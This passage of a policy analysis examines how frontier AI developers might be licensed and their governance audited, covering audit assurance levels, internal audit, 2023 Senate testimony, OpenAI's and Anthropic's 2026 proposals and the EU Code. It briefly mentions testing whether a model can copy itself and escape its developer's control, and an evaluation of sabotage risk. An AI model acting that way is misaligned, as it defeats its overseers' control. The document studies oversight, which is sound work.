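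The reply justifies examining the largest companies, but even according to the reply, this would leave a potentially large danger unaddressed. The objection affects who needs a licence more than what an applicant should have to show. A legislature could keep the same organizational criteria and either lower the threshold or add a second one based on models. It would then have to make those criteria affordable for small firms.

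### Auditing the whole company

A regulator that covers companies still needs a way to find out how they are run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors do this with access to confidential information. The auditors would check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true. They would also compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The paper's 48 listed authors, who include Ball, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, do not necessarily endorse every claim.

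The case for auditing the company as a whole rests on what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the risk overall. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's flagship product, while a riskier model is in use internally or at a particular customer.
- The auditor tests a system, and the company later relaxes a filter or gives the system a new tool.
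- Each component is safe by itself, but the company combines them into something that is not.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that hold the model weights are not.

Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance together. Governance includes how the company decides to develop and deploy models, how it responds to incidents, who is responsible for what, and its safety culture. Brundage and colleagues value this information partly because it helps an auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a reassuring test report deserves less trust if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

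The proposal calls for private firms to perform most audits, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards and supervise the auditors. The arrangement resembles financial auditing, and the proposal cites the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Its safeguards include waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and disclosure of financial ties.

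### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence its conclusions warrant. Higher levels take longer and require more access. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about the organization | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
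|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organization chart, list of key staff, written statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Records of governance decisions, past incidents, safety documents, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
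| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system through an interface like the one customers use, but with access to several versions and the ability to switch some safeguards off. They read the documents the company provides and ask key staff about governance and reporting lines. This can expose an obvious gap between a policy and its supporting documents, but it can't establish whether people follow the policy, because the auditors largely take the company's word. In the example of the engineer with the power-grid finding, they could confirm that the company has a procedure for such findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first audits at this level was done by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which reviewed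 Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They get partial access to the inner workings of important systems, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the models they examine are the ones in use. To assess the organization, they read release checklists and records of problems staff escalated, and interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. If their sample included the relevant launch, they could discover that an engineer reported a finding and a manager buried it. They can identify carelessness and departures from policy in the areas they examine, but would probably miss a problem elsewhere in the company or a determined effort to hide one.

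AAL-3 gives auditors full access to all models and the authority to investigate anything. They follow major decisions as the company makes them, so they could see the engineer's message and the manager's reply that week. AAL-3 is also the first level whose listed methods include an assessment of safety culture across departments. Interviews at AAL-2 might well reveal a habit of cutting corners, but a few interviews are weaker evidence than years of observation. Auditors at AAL-3 should detect most concealment but could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as a plot among several parties or tampering with the monitoring equipment.

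Under AAL-4, auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the company, specialists verify the hardware, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing theft or hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. The extra measures would mostly help uncover secret training runs and falsified records. They would add less to an assessment of culture, because a surprise inspection is more likely to reveal an undeclared computer than engineers' fear of their managers.

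### Confidence without a pass mark

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A law that required "an AAL-2 audit" would therefore specify how thorough the audit must be without setting a standard for the company to meet.

A licensing authority would have to set both. Suppose an AAL-1 audit of one applicant finds no glaring problems, while an AAL-3 audit of another finds that managers overruled two safety objections last year. The second applicant looks worse, but perhaps only because its auditors saw more. If the authority punished it for the finding, other companies would learn to choose the shallowest audit available. The authority should therefore require the same audit level from all comparable applicants before comparing their results.

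Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A regulator that based licences on those levels could consider decision records and some actual practice. Requiring a good safety culture as well would be difficult, since the method they list for assessing it belongs to a level they did not yet consider feasible. Even an AAL-2 audit would take longer than the 60 days that the Center for AI Policy's draft gave its judges, so an applicant would need to commission the audit well before applying.

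If auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own policies, a company with undemanding policies will do well. Comparing companies with best practice helps only where people agree on what best practice is.

Other parts of the proposal would transfer well to a licence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-moving matters such as governance and culture once or twice a year, and their conclusions would lapse when the main assumptions behind them no longer held. Companies could also fix problems before the auditors publish, which is good for safety but means the published report might describe a better-run company than the auditors first found. A licensing authority should ask for the full report, including what the company had to fix.

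### Which practices experts supported in 2023

Expert opinion is one possible source for the missing standard. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked specialists what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from these companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of the 51 who responded, 25 worked at the companies. Each rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could also answer "I don't know".

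A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. Support was nearly unanimous for testing models, but lower and less emphatic for organizational practices.

| Practice | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Didn't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Third-party audits of models | 98.0% | 84.3% | 0% | 51 |
| External red teams | 98.0% | 82.4% | 0% | 51 |
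| Third-party audits of governance | 86.5% | 45.9% | 5.4% | 37 |
| Internal audit team | 86.3% | 51.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Background checks on directors, executives and key staff | 81.6% | 50.0% | 5.3% | 38 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 54.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 50.0% | 10.5% | 38 |
| Enterprise risk management | 56.9% | 27.5% | 25.5% | 51 |

Much of the difference reflects uncertainty rather than opposition. Only 5.9% disagreed with enterprise risk management, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know what it was. Among the 38 people who gave an opinion, 29 (76%) agreed. By the same calculation, agreement was 91% for a board risk committee and 88% for a chief risk officer. So experts in 2023 were less familiar with corporate governance than with model testing, but few opposed it.

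On average across all statements, people at the companies agreed with the practices more than academics or people from civil society did. They agreed less than academics on internal audit, averaging 1.12 compared with 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2, but with so few respondents this difference could be due to chance.

None of the 50 survey statements mentions safety culture. When asked what was missing, one respondent suggested that companies should promote a culture of internal deliberation and critique, and evaluate whether they are succeeding. Another suggested adequate protection for whistleblowers. Other respondents did not rate these suggestions.

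The survey could help a legislature choose criteria that specialists would accept, but it is weak evidence that any of them reduces risk. The statements were deliberately abstract, and respondents did not explain their answers. Someone who agreed that a company should have a chief risk officer did not necessarily think that a company without one should lose its licence, and respondents did not say how much power the officer needs. The sample also probably over-represented people the researchers knew. According to Schuett and colleagues, the leading companies did not appear from public information to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. That describes 2023, so it should not count against a developer that applies for a licence now.

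### An auditor inside the company

Internal audit could supply the authority with evidence between outside audits. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) requires the audit team to be independent of senior management and to report directly to the board. A team of engineers that checks its own model would not qualify.

He places the team in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product are the first line. Risk specialists who support and challenge them are the second, and internal auditors are the third. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Part-time directors need this second opinion because they otherwise depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

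Schuett expects three benefits. The first is that internal auditors could find weak risk management. They might notice that nobody tests for a certain capability, or that the people who interpret a worrying test result also want to launch. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to check whether a company takes its promise to pause development seriously, since pausing would be very expensive.

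The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information, and some of them then had to resign. He does not claim that an internal audit team would have prevented this. The third benefit is that the team could receive reports from whistleblowers, who may trust it more than a department that answers to management. If a manager had threatened the engineer who had the power-grid finding, the engineer could have gone to the internal auditors, who could have told the board before the launch.

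Internal audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it helps only if the auditors can recognize bad practice. Schuett reports that studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This is encouraging, but fraud has established signs, and a dangerous capability in a new model may not have any.

The shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI might be easier to solve than the risk of capture. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audit teams made up of employees, outside firms or both. In the mixed arrangement, called co-sourcing, the company's own auditors control the plan and report to the board, while outside specialists help with particular audits, such as a cybersecurity audit. Outsiders also make the result more credible. A small developer could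 get expert help this way without hiring a full team, but would still need someone to follow up on the findings.

A licensing authority could check only that the audit team exists, but it would be better to examine the team's reporting line, its last few reports and what the board did about them. If the auditors warned three times that the company had skipped certain tests and the board did nothing, that would be strong evidence of bad governance. There is no agreed number of ignored warnings after which a company should lose its licence. If every critical finding threatened the licence, managers would press the auditors to write fewer of them, so it would make sense to penalize a company for ignoring a finding and not for having one.

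### Scoring safety culture from documents

Outside assessments of AI developers concentrate on what models can do. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that these assessments comparatively rarely cover safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) attempts to score part of it by grading the safety frameworks that developers publish. Its criteria include "risk culture", roughly whether the company builds attention to risk into its everyday work, and "speak-up culture", whether staff can safely raise concerns.

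For example, the framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gets 50% for risk culture because it mentions employee surveys. It would need to cover further measures, such as training, to score higher. It gets 75% for speak-up culture. xAI promises that employees can report non-compliance anonymously without retaliation and can take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but it gives few details.

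This method takes few resources, and anyone can check the scores against the published text. But as with any written evidence of culture, a company whose employees are afraid to object could raise its score by adding a paragraph about training, and one with excellent habits could score badly because it never described them. The credit for staff surveys is particularly doubtful. According to the passage quoted in support of the score, xAI surveys employees on their views and projections of future AI developments, such as capability gains and benchmark results. The answers could help with forecasting but would not show whether employees feel able to report a problem.

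A licensing authority could better use such scores to decide what to investigate. If a framework promises anonymous reporting, an auditor with AAL-2 access could ask how many reports employees made last year, what the company changed as a result, and whether the people who raised concerns openly still work there. A legislature that instead required a minimum score for a licence would have to decide whether 50% is enough, without evidence that a company scoring 75% behaves more safely than one scoring 50%.

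## What AI companies have told Congress and proposed themselves

AI developers have described how they are run in their safety frameworks and in testimony to Congress, where they have also proposed rules for the whole industry. Their descriptions of themselves are easy to mistake for proposals. In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that a non-profit governed OpenAI, but he did not suggest that other developers should need such an arrangement to get a licence.

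Altman testified on 16 May to the subcommittee that Blumenthal and Hawley led, four months before the two senators published their framework. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, also includes testimony from Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded AI companies. Each witness gave a prepared statement and then answered questions. The statements are better evidence of what a company wanted, because it had time to choose the words, while the answers show how much further a witness would go when a senator pressed them.

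### Altman's licence for the most capable models

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. He was firmer under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about an agency to oversee them. He also agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away.

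Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's reply is the most complete version of his proposal:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, ensure compliance with safety standards and have the power to withdraw licences.
2. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities and include specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One example was whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
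3. Independent experts would audit whether the model meets the standards, for example by reaching a set percentage on a particular question.

All of this concerns the model, including the audits, for which Altman wanted experts who could say whether "the model is or isn't in compliance". A company with a reckless chief executive could get and keep its licence as long as its models passed.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, and gave two off-the-cuff examples: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence,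 not for the models of 2023. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects with less capable models would work under a different set of rules.

Altman wanted licences for developing models as well as releasing them, and he told Hawley that what mattered was standards "a model needs to pass before training". But a model can't be tested before it is trained. An authority could instead test the developer's previous model, or look at the training plan, the company's security and its record with earlier models. Most of that evidence is organizational, so a development licence would probably involve some scrutiny of the company even if nobody intended it.

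Altman came closest to proposing an organizational condition in his written answers of 22 June to senators' follow-up questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He wrote that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. Security depends heavily on staff and procedures, and someone has to assess the risks, but the answer does not specify who should do this or whether they must be independent of the people who want to launch.

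Altman noted that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. British nuclear and financial regulators, at least, also judge the management of the companies they license. Altman borrowed the idea of a licence from such industries but did not propose that regulators judge a company's management.

### Practices that OpenAI described but did not propose

In written questions, Kennedy asked for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. Altman enclosed the system card for GPT-4, a document on how OpenAI had tested the model, and explained how the company decided on a release. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times it made a broader judgement, such as whether its understanding of a risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point that it believed to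 be safe enough.

OpenAI had proposed pass-or-fail tests for everyone but relied partly on judgement for its own releases. This was not improper, because nobody had a reliable set of tests in 2023. However, if people at OpenAI were deciding when the company understood a risk well enough, it mattered who they were and whether they would gain from an early launch.

Part of the answer was a safety board. According to Altman, it gave heightened review to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones, and it could order further analysis. Models technically comparable to those already on the market did not go to the board, though they might still undergo other evaluations. The board would therefore have considered the engineer's power-grid finding only if OpenAI had already classed the model as a large step forward. Altman described this as a snapshot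 of current practice and did not propose that licensees should have such a board. He also did not explain who sat on OpenAI's safety board or whether it could stop a launch that he wanted.

OpenAI's governance came up in the same way. Altman opened by telling the senators that OpenAI's mission and charter committed it to distributing AI's benefits broadly and to safety. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in the company. Senator Cory Booker asked him to explain the non-profit structure and said he believed in Altman's values. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, vouched for his sincerity. Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that "Sam Altman is night and day compared to other CEOs," according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

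The senators were loosely asking whether Altman was a fit and proper person. They considered his financial interests, his honesty and who had control over him, which are much the same matters that British financial regulators consider. They spent only a few minutes on this, with no standard and no documents, and nobody suggested that a licensing agency should carry out a proper assessment.

Marcus gave a good reason for licence conditions on governance, although he did not ask for them himself. "Missions drift," he warned in his opening statement. OpenAI had started out promising to work without the need for a financial return, and seven years later, in his view, it was largely beholden to Microsoft. Near the end of the hearing, he added that even if a company has good values, other people can buy it and do what they like with it. His own proposals were a safety review before wide deployment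 and an agency that could recall products. A licence that depended only on model tests would have been unaffected by the upheaval on OpenAI's board six months after the hearing, whereas British nuclear licences cover changes to the board.

### IBM's ethics board

IBM took almost the opposite position. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. She compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and wrote that the rules for those products depend on the use, not the wrench. Under her proposal, companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems and test them for bias.

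But she also named two organizational duties that Altman had not. She said a company that develops or uses AI should designate a lead AI ethics official, responsible for its strategy on trustworthy AI, and set up an AI ethics board or something similar to guide the work. IBM had done both, and Montgomery co-chaired the board. She reported that the board had been central to IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products. This is better evidence of the board's influence than an organization chart would be, although it comes from the board's own co-chair.

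It is less clear whether IBM wanted the law to require any of this. Montgomery's written statement says that companies "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, but she left out the bracketed words when she delivered a shorter version aloud. Three weeks later, Senator Richard Durbin asked in written questions which regulations IBM supported. *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) lists seven items, including disclosure to consumers, impact assessments and federal precedence over state laws, but neither the ethics official nor the ethics board. IBM's support for a legal duty is therefore limited to the bracketed words in the written statement.

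Montgomery wrote in her statement that a company "has no business in the marketplace" if it will not declare its principles and set up the staff and procedures needed to follow them. A licensing regime could adopt that as a criterion, but the only licence she had in mind was one granted by society, which customers would enforce by taking their business elsewhere. Customer pressure is a weak safeguard here because customers cannot see how a developer treats an engineer who reports problems, and the people at risk from a cyberattack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped to plan it.

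Montgomery's answers about a new agency varied with the questioner. The U.S. Senate record and her later writing give this sequence:

- Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology. She replied, "I don't think so." Asked whether AI tools should require a licence, she said that some of them potentially should.
- She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators could already act in their own fields and that she did not want to slow them down. She accepted his point that they lacked resources and legal powers.
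- Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a specialized, nimble agency as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said. But when he asked whether Congress should start designing one, she encouraged it to make sure that it understood the technology and had the skills and resources to regulate its uses, before ending with "So, yes."
- IBM's written answers in June left enforcement to "relevant regulatory agencies" and did not mention a new one.
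- In an opinion article for The Hill after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to use what it already had and "not create something new from scratch".

IBM opposed a new agency whenever it had time to consider its words, and the answer its witness gave Booker looks like politeness under pressure. She therefore opposed a licensing agency and called for internal governance, but she never connected the two. Her tentative yes to Graham was about licences for tools, and she did not suggest that a company would need an ethics board to get one.

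Montgomery's position on private lawsuits shifted in a similar way. Hawley had proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its makers. When Blumenthal said the duty of care Montgomery had mentioned would fit that idea, she replied that this was "exactly right". In its June list, IBM preferred enforcement by regulators to a private right of action. This matters because, where no licence is required, a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can obtain a company's internal records and learn how its managers behaved.

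If Congress had enacted the two duties IBM proposed, they would probably have changed little at a frontier developer. They would have applied to every company that develops or uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so the standard would have had to be low. Montgomery did not suggest giving the ethics official or the board the power to delay a product, and a developer could have had the official report to the head of sales.

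### From a licence to an evaluation

That year the subcommittee also heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 25 July (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*) and Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). By the time Smith testified, the senators had published their framework. It required four programmes, which gave a licensing body more to examine inside a company than Altman's plan had.

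Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, this time with Smith and the heads of the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his testimony in 2023. He praised American innovation and entrepreneurship, and said the country needed to keep doing what had worked for so long and avoid a silly mistake. The contrast may be partly due to the senators, whose main concern in 2023 had been safety and regulation.

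The clearest evidence of a change is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, whose subject and wording the company chose itself. It is a blueprint for a federal law that would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models for developers who volunteer them, would assess each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

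In 2023 Sam Altman wanted an agency that could take away a company's licence. Three years later, OpenAI's blueprint proposed an evaluator that could not delay a release beyond a fixed date. The blueprint's closest equivalent to a refusal is a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized evaluation. A developer that avoided evaluation would lose its government customers, but the blueprint does not require a system to do well in the evaluation for agencies to use it.

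Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. If Congress gave CAISI a tight deadline and too few staff, a developer could wait for the deadline to pass.

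### Scrutiny of the company in OpenAI's blueprint

The same blueprint goes much further into the developer's organization than anything Altman proposed in 2023. The law would require:

- an annual independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, covering its internal controls and governance structures
- protection of unreleased model weights against insiders as well as outside attackers
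- reports of critical safety incidents
- protection from retaliation for employees who report credible concerns about severe risks or safety failures, whether to the company's leaders or to regulators
- periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI has certified, with early attention to how the company monitors its systems and to very capable models that it uses only internally

These proposals would create legal duties rather than describe OpenAI's own practices, which is a real advance on the safety board of 2023. A developer that failed to meet its obligations would face "enforceable consequences", which the blueprint does not define. None of the duties is a condition for releasing a model. OpenAI had dropped the power to refuse permission from its proposals and added scrutiny of the company.

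The engineer's finding, four days before launch, shows how the parts would work together. CAISI might already have finished its evaluation using the earlier, more reassuring test. The company would not have to report the finding as an incident, because the reporting duty covers only deployed models and unauthorized access to weights. If a manager told the engineer to keep quiet, the engineer could go to a regulator with legal protection, but the regulator could not stop the launch under the blueprint. There could be consequences only if an auditor discovered the matter, perhaps months later, and concluded that the company had departed from its framework.

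The main safeguard in this example is whistleblower protection, which depends on the meaning of "severe risks". Khan notes that the blueprint never defines the term, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all rely on it. OpenAI names cyberattacks among these risks, so the engineer would probably be protected, but an employee with a less obvious concern would have to guess whether the protection applied. Khan expects similar trouble with "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later companies still had no settled definition of the incidents they must report.

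She also observes that an audit against a developer's own framework cannot establish whether the developer's public reports are complete or whether it has redacted too much. OpenAI wants common standards for the audits. Nobody has written them yet, but they could eventually specify what a sound governance structure looks like.

Khan also questions the choice of private auditors. There are roughly five frontier developers, and she thinks a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of certified assessors. Brundage and colleagues prefer private firms because the government is short of AI experts. That shortage matters more for testing models than for examining management, since nuclear and financial regulators already employ people to examine management.

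### Anthropic's framework and the embedded evaluators

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework and an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Khan describes the proposal as a testing regime like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. It is closer to what Altman wanted in 2023 than OpenAI's blueprint is. The power to reverse a deployment is particularly useful because some problems appear only after release.

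On that description, the government would act when a deployment fails a test, but not when a company is badly managed. The comparison with aviation could support a wider rule, though, because the FAA certifies airlines and manufacturers' quality systems as well as aircraft designs. A legislature that took the analogy seriously would want to know how a developer checks its own work, and would have a precedent for making permission depend on those checks.

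The five questions separate the proposals as follows.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | IBM, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026, as Khan describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational matter | Security and risk assessment | Internal governance | Internal controls, governance structures, insider threats, whistleblowing | None |
| What the developer must have | "State-of-the-art" security and safeguards | Ethics official and ethics board | A safety framework that it follows | Deployments that pass tests |
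| Evidence | Model tests and audits of models | Not specified | Annual audits and periodic technical assessments | Test results |
| Who judges | New agency and independent experts | Not specified | Independent auditors; CAISI for models | Government |
| What follows a failure | Loss of the licence | Customers leave | Unspecified penalties, with no block on release | Government blocks or reverses the deployment |

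In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises that did not depend on Congress. Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators, who would work inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who is in the building every day could learn things that no model test would reveal, such as which objections people stop raising as a launch approaches. Brundage and colleagues reserved that kind of continuous observation for their higher levels of assurance. To judge the company rather than just test its models, the evaluator would need terms that allow them to attend release meetings and speak to staff in private. The pledges specify who judges but not by what standard. They also create no legal consequence for a bad report, and companies can end them because they are voluntary.

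### The capture objection

Companies that help write the criteria by which a regulator will judge them may choose criteria that suit them. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, and Marcus described rules that look like action while "nothing really happens" except that small companies stay out of the market because they can't bear the burden. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch, and that this had been the American experience for a hundred years.

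Blumenthal was concerned more with knowledge than with motives. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". The same problem arose when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman replied that he loved his current job, and offered to recommend people who could administer them. He was answering a direct question, and there were few experts in 2023, but a regulator staffed from OpenAI's list would have found it hard to refuse OpenAI a licence.

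The 2023 testimony gives the objection some support, because neither IBM nor OpenAI proposed an organizational criterion that it said it did not meet. IBM proposed an ethics official and an ethics board, and had both. Altman proposed dangerous-capability tests and outside experts, and told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months on such work before releasing GPT-4. He wanted to build on the standards that OpenAI had developed for that release.

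Altman replied that the rules should weigh most heavily on the companies leading the field. He told Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies, while start-ups and open-source projects kept room to work. He told Booker that there needed to be "incredible scrutiny" of OpenAI and its competitors. In 2026 OpenAI similarly said that a federal law should reduce risk without locking in today's industry structure. It added that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

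Khan considers the protection for small firms "asserted rather than engineered". A start-up about to reach the frontier would still have to undergo the audits and evaluations, and whether it could afford them depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, neither of which OpenAI specifies. This criticism seems right, and it would apply equally to a licence. Although a high threshold protects companies that never intend to compete with OpenAI, it gives little help to a start-up that does.

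The reply also doesn't address the content of the criteria. OpenAI wants an institution that can update its standards as the technology changes. Khan warns that such a body is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, and that the blueprint omits the usual protections, such as public notice of a proposed change, a chance to comment and a reasoned explanation. She also notes that CAISI would develop its measurement methods together with the companies it measures. Organizational criteria have an advantage here because CAISI can define an independent audit committee without OpenAI's help, whereas it may need that help to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research.

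AI companies have sometimes taken positions against their own interests. Altman did not ask for non-profit control as a licence condition, though Google would have found it far harder to meet than OpenAI. He also agreed that an agency should be able to put OpenAI out of business. In 2026 OpenAI opposed blanket protection from liability for severe harms, although such protection would benefit developers. A fairer test of a company's proposal is whether the company could fail its own criteria. IBM could not have failed the two duties it proposed. OpenAI might well fail an honest audit of its internal controls, but that would not stop it from releasing a model.

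Hawley proposed letting injured people sue instead of creating an agency. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but answered that they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Courts are harder for an industry to capture than an agency is, and they can examine how managers behaved. But they do so after the harm, so they would be better as a complement to a licence than as a replacement.

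### Why a company might prefer tests of its models

None of the witnesses explained why Altman's proposed licence would require tests of models but no review of management. The explanation below is inferred from the companies' position; no company has stated it.

If a model fails a test because it gives too much help with malware, the developer has an engineering problem and can retrain the model or add a filter, then apply again. But if the finding is that the chief executive ignores the safety staff, the chief executive is the one who would have to fix the problem, and probably also decides what the company tells Congress.

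Tests are also easier to prepare for than inspections. A developer can run a published test before it applies and be fairly confident of the result, but it cannot rehearse what two hundred employees will tell an inspector in private. Inspections also leave records, and a note that managers dismissed an objection could be used in court after an accident. A bad test result may delay one product, while a finding against the management could delay all of them.

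There is a less self-interested explanation for Altman's list. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that some people might use AI to kill everyone, and tests for dangerous capabilities are a natural answer. The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that spring also favoured model testing most strongly, so the list may simply reflect what most people in the field then thought important.

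IBM's opposite preference is just as consistent with self-interest. It sold AI tools to other businesses, and requiring a licence for the technology could have delayed its products. It already had an ethics board, so requiring one would have added no cost.

In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI volunteered for annual audits of its governance, which is evidence that developers do not always avoid scrutiny of their management. Under that scheme, however, a bad audit could not stop a release. According to Khan, Anthropic accepted that the government could stop a release if the deployment failed its tests. Neither proposal would let the government block a model because of how its developer is run.

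## Organizational duties in frontier AI rules that need no licence

Some of the most detailed wording on how an AI developer should be run comes from rules that don't require a licence to release a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such rules, and members of Congress and the White House added drafts and promises in 2026. Licensing proposals could borrow from them, but how useful a clause would be depends on what it demands. One clause may require a developer to have a particular arrangement, such as a risk committee, while another may only require it to describe whatever arrangement it has or to let an outsider check it. An authority could refuse a licence to an applicant without a risk committee, but a developer can meet a duty to describe its arrangement even if the arrangement is bad, as long as the description is honest.

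### Four roles in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter for the European Commission, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on licensing, was vice-chair of one of the working groups. Internal governance, which that paper left out of its minimum standards, is one of ten commitments in the Code.

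The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides Commitment 8 into clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture. The part on responsibilities describes four roles and who should hold them.

| Role | In a large developer | In a smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A board committee, or an independent council or board | May be one board member |
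| Ownership of the risks, including the response to incidents | Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research | The same |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | At least one executive |
| Assurance that the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board reviews it periodically |

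Below the board, the roles follow the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommended for internal audit. Separating risk ownership from risk monitoring matters most, because it keeps the person who assesses a model's risks from also being responsible for shipping it. For smaller developers, the text does not repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and product development. A founder who runs research might therefore also monitor its risks, although a strict reader could apply the rule to smaller developers too.

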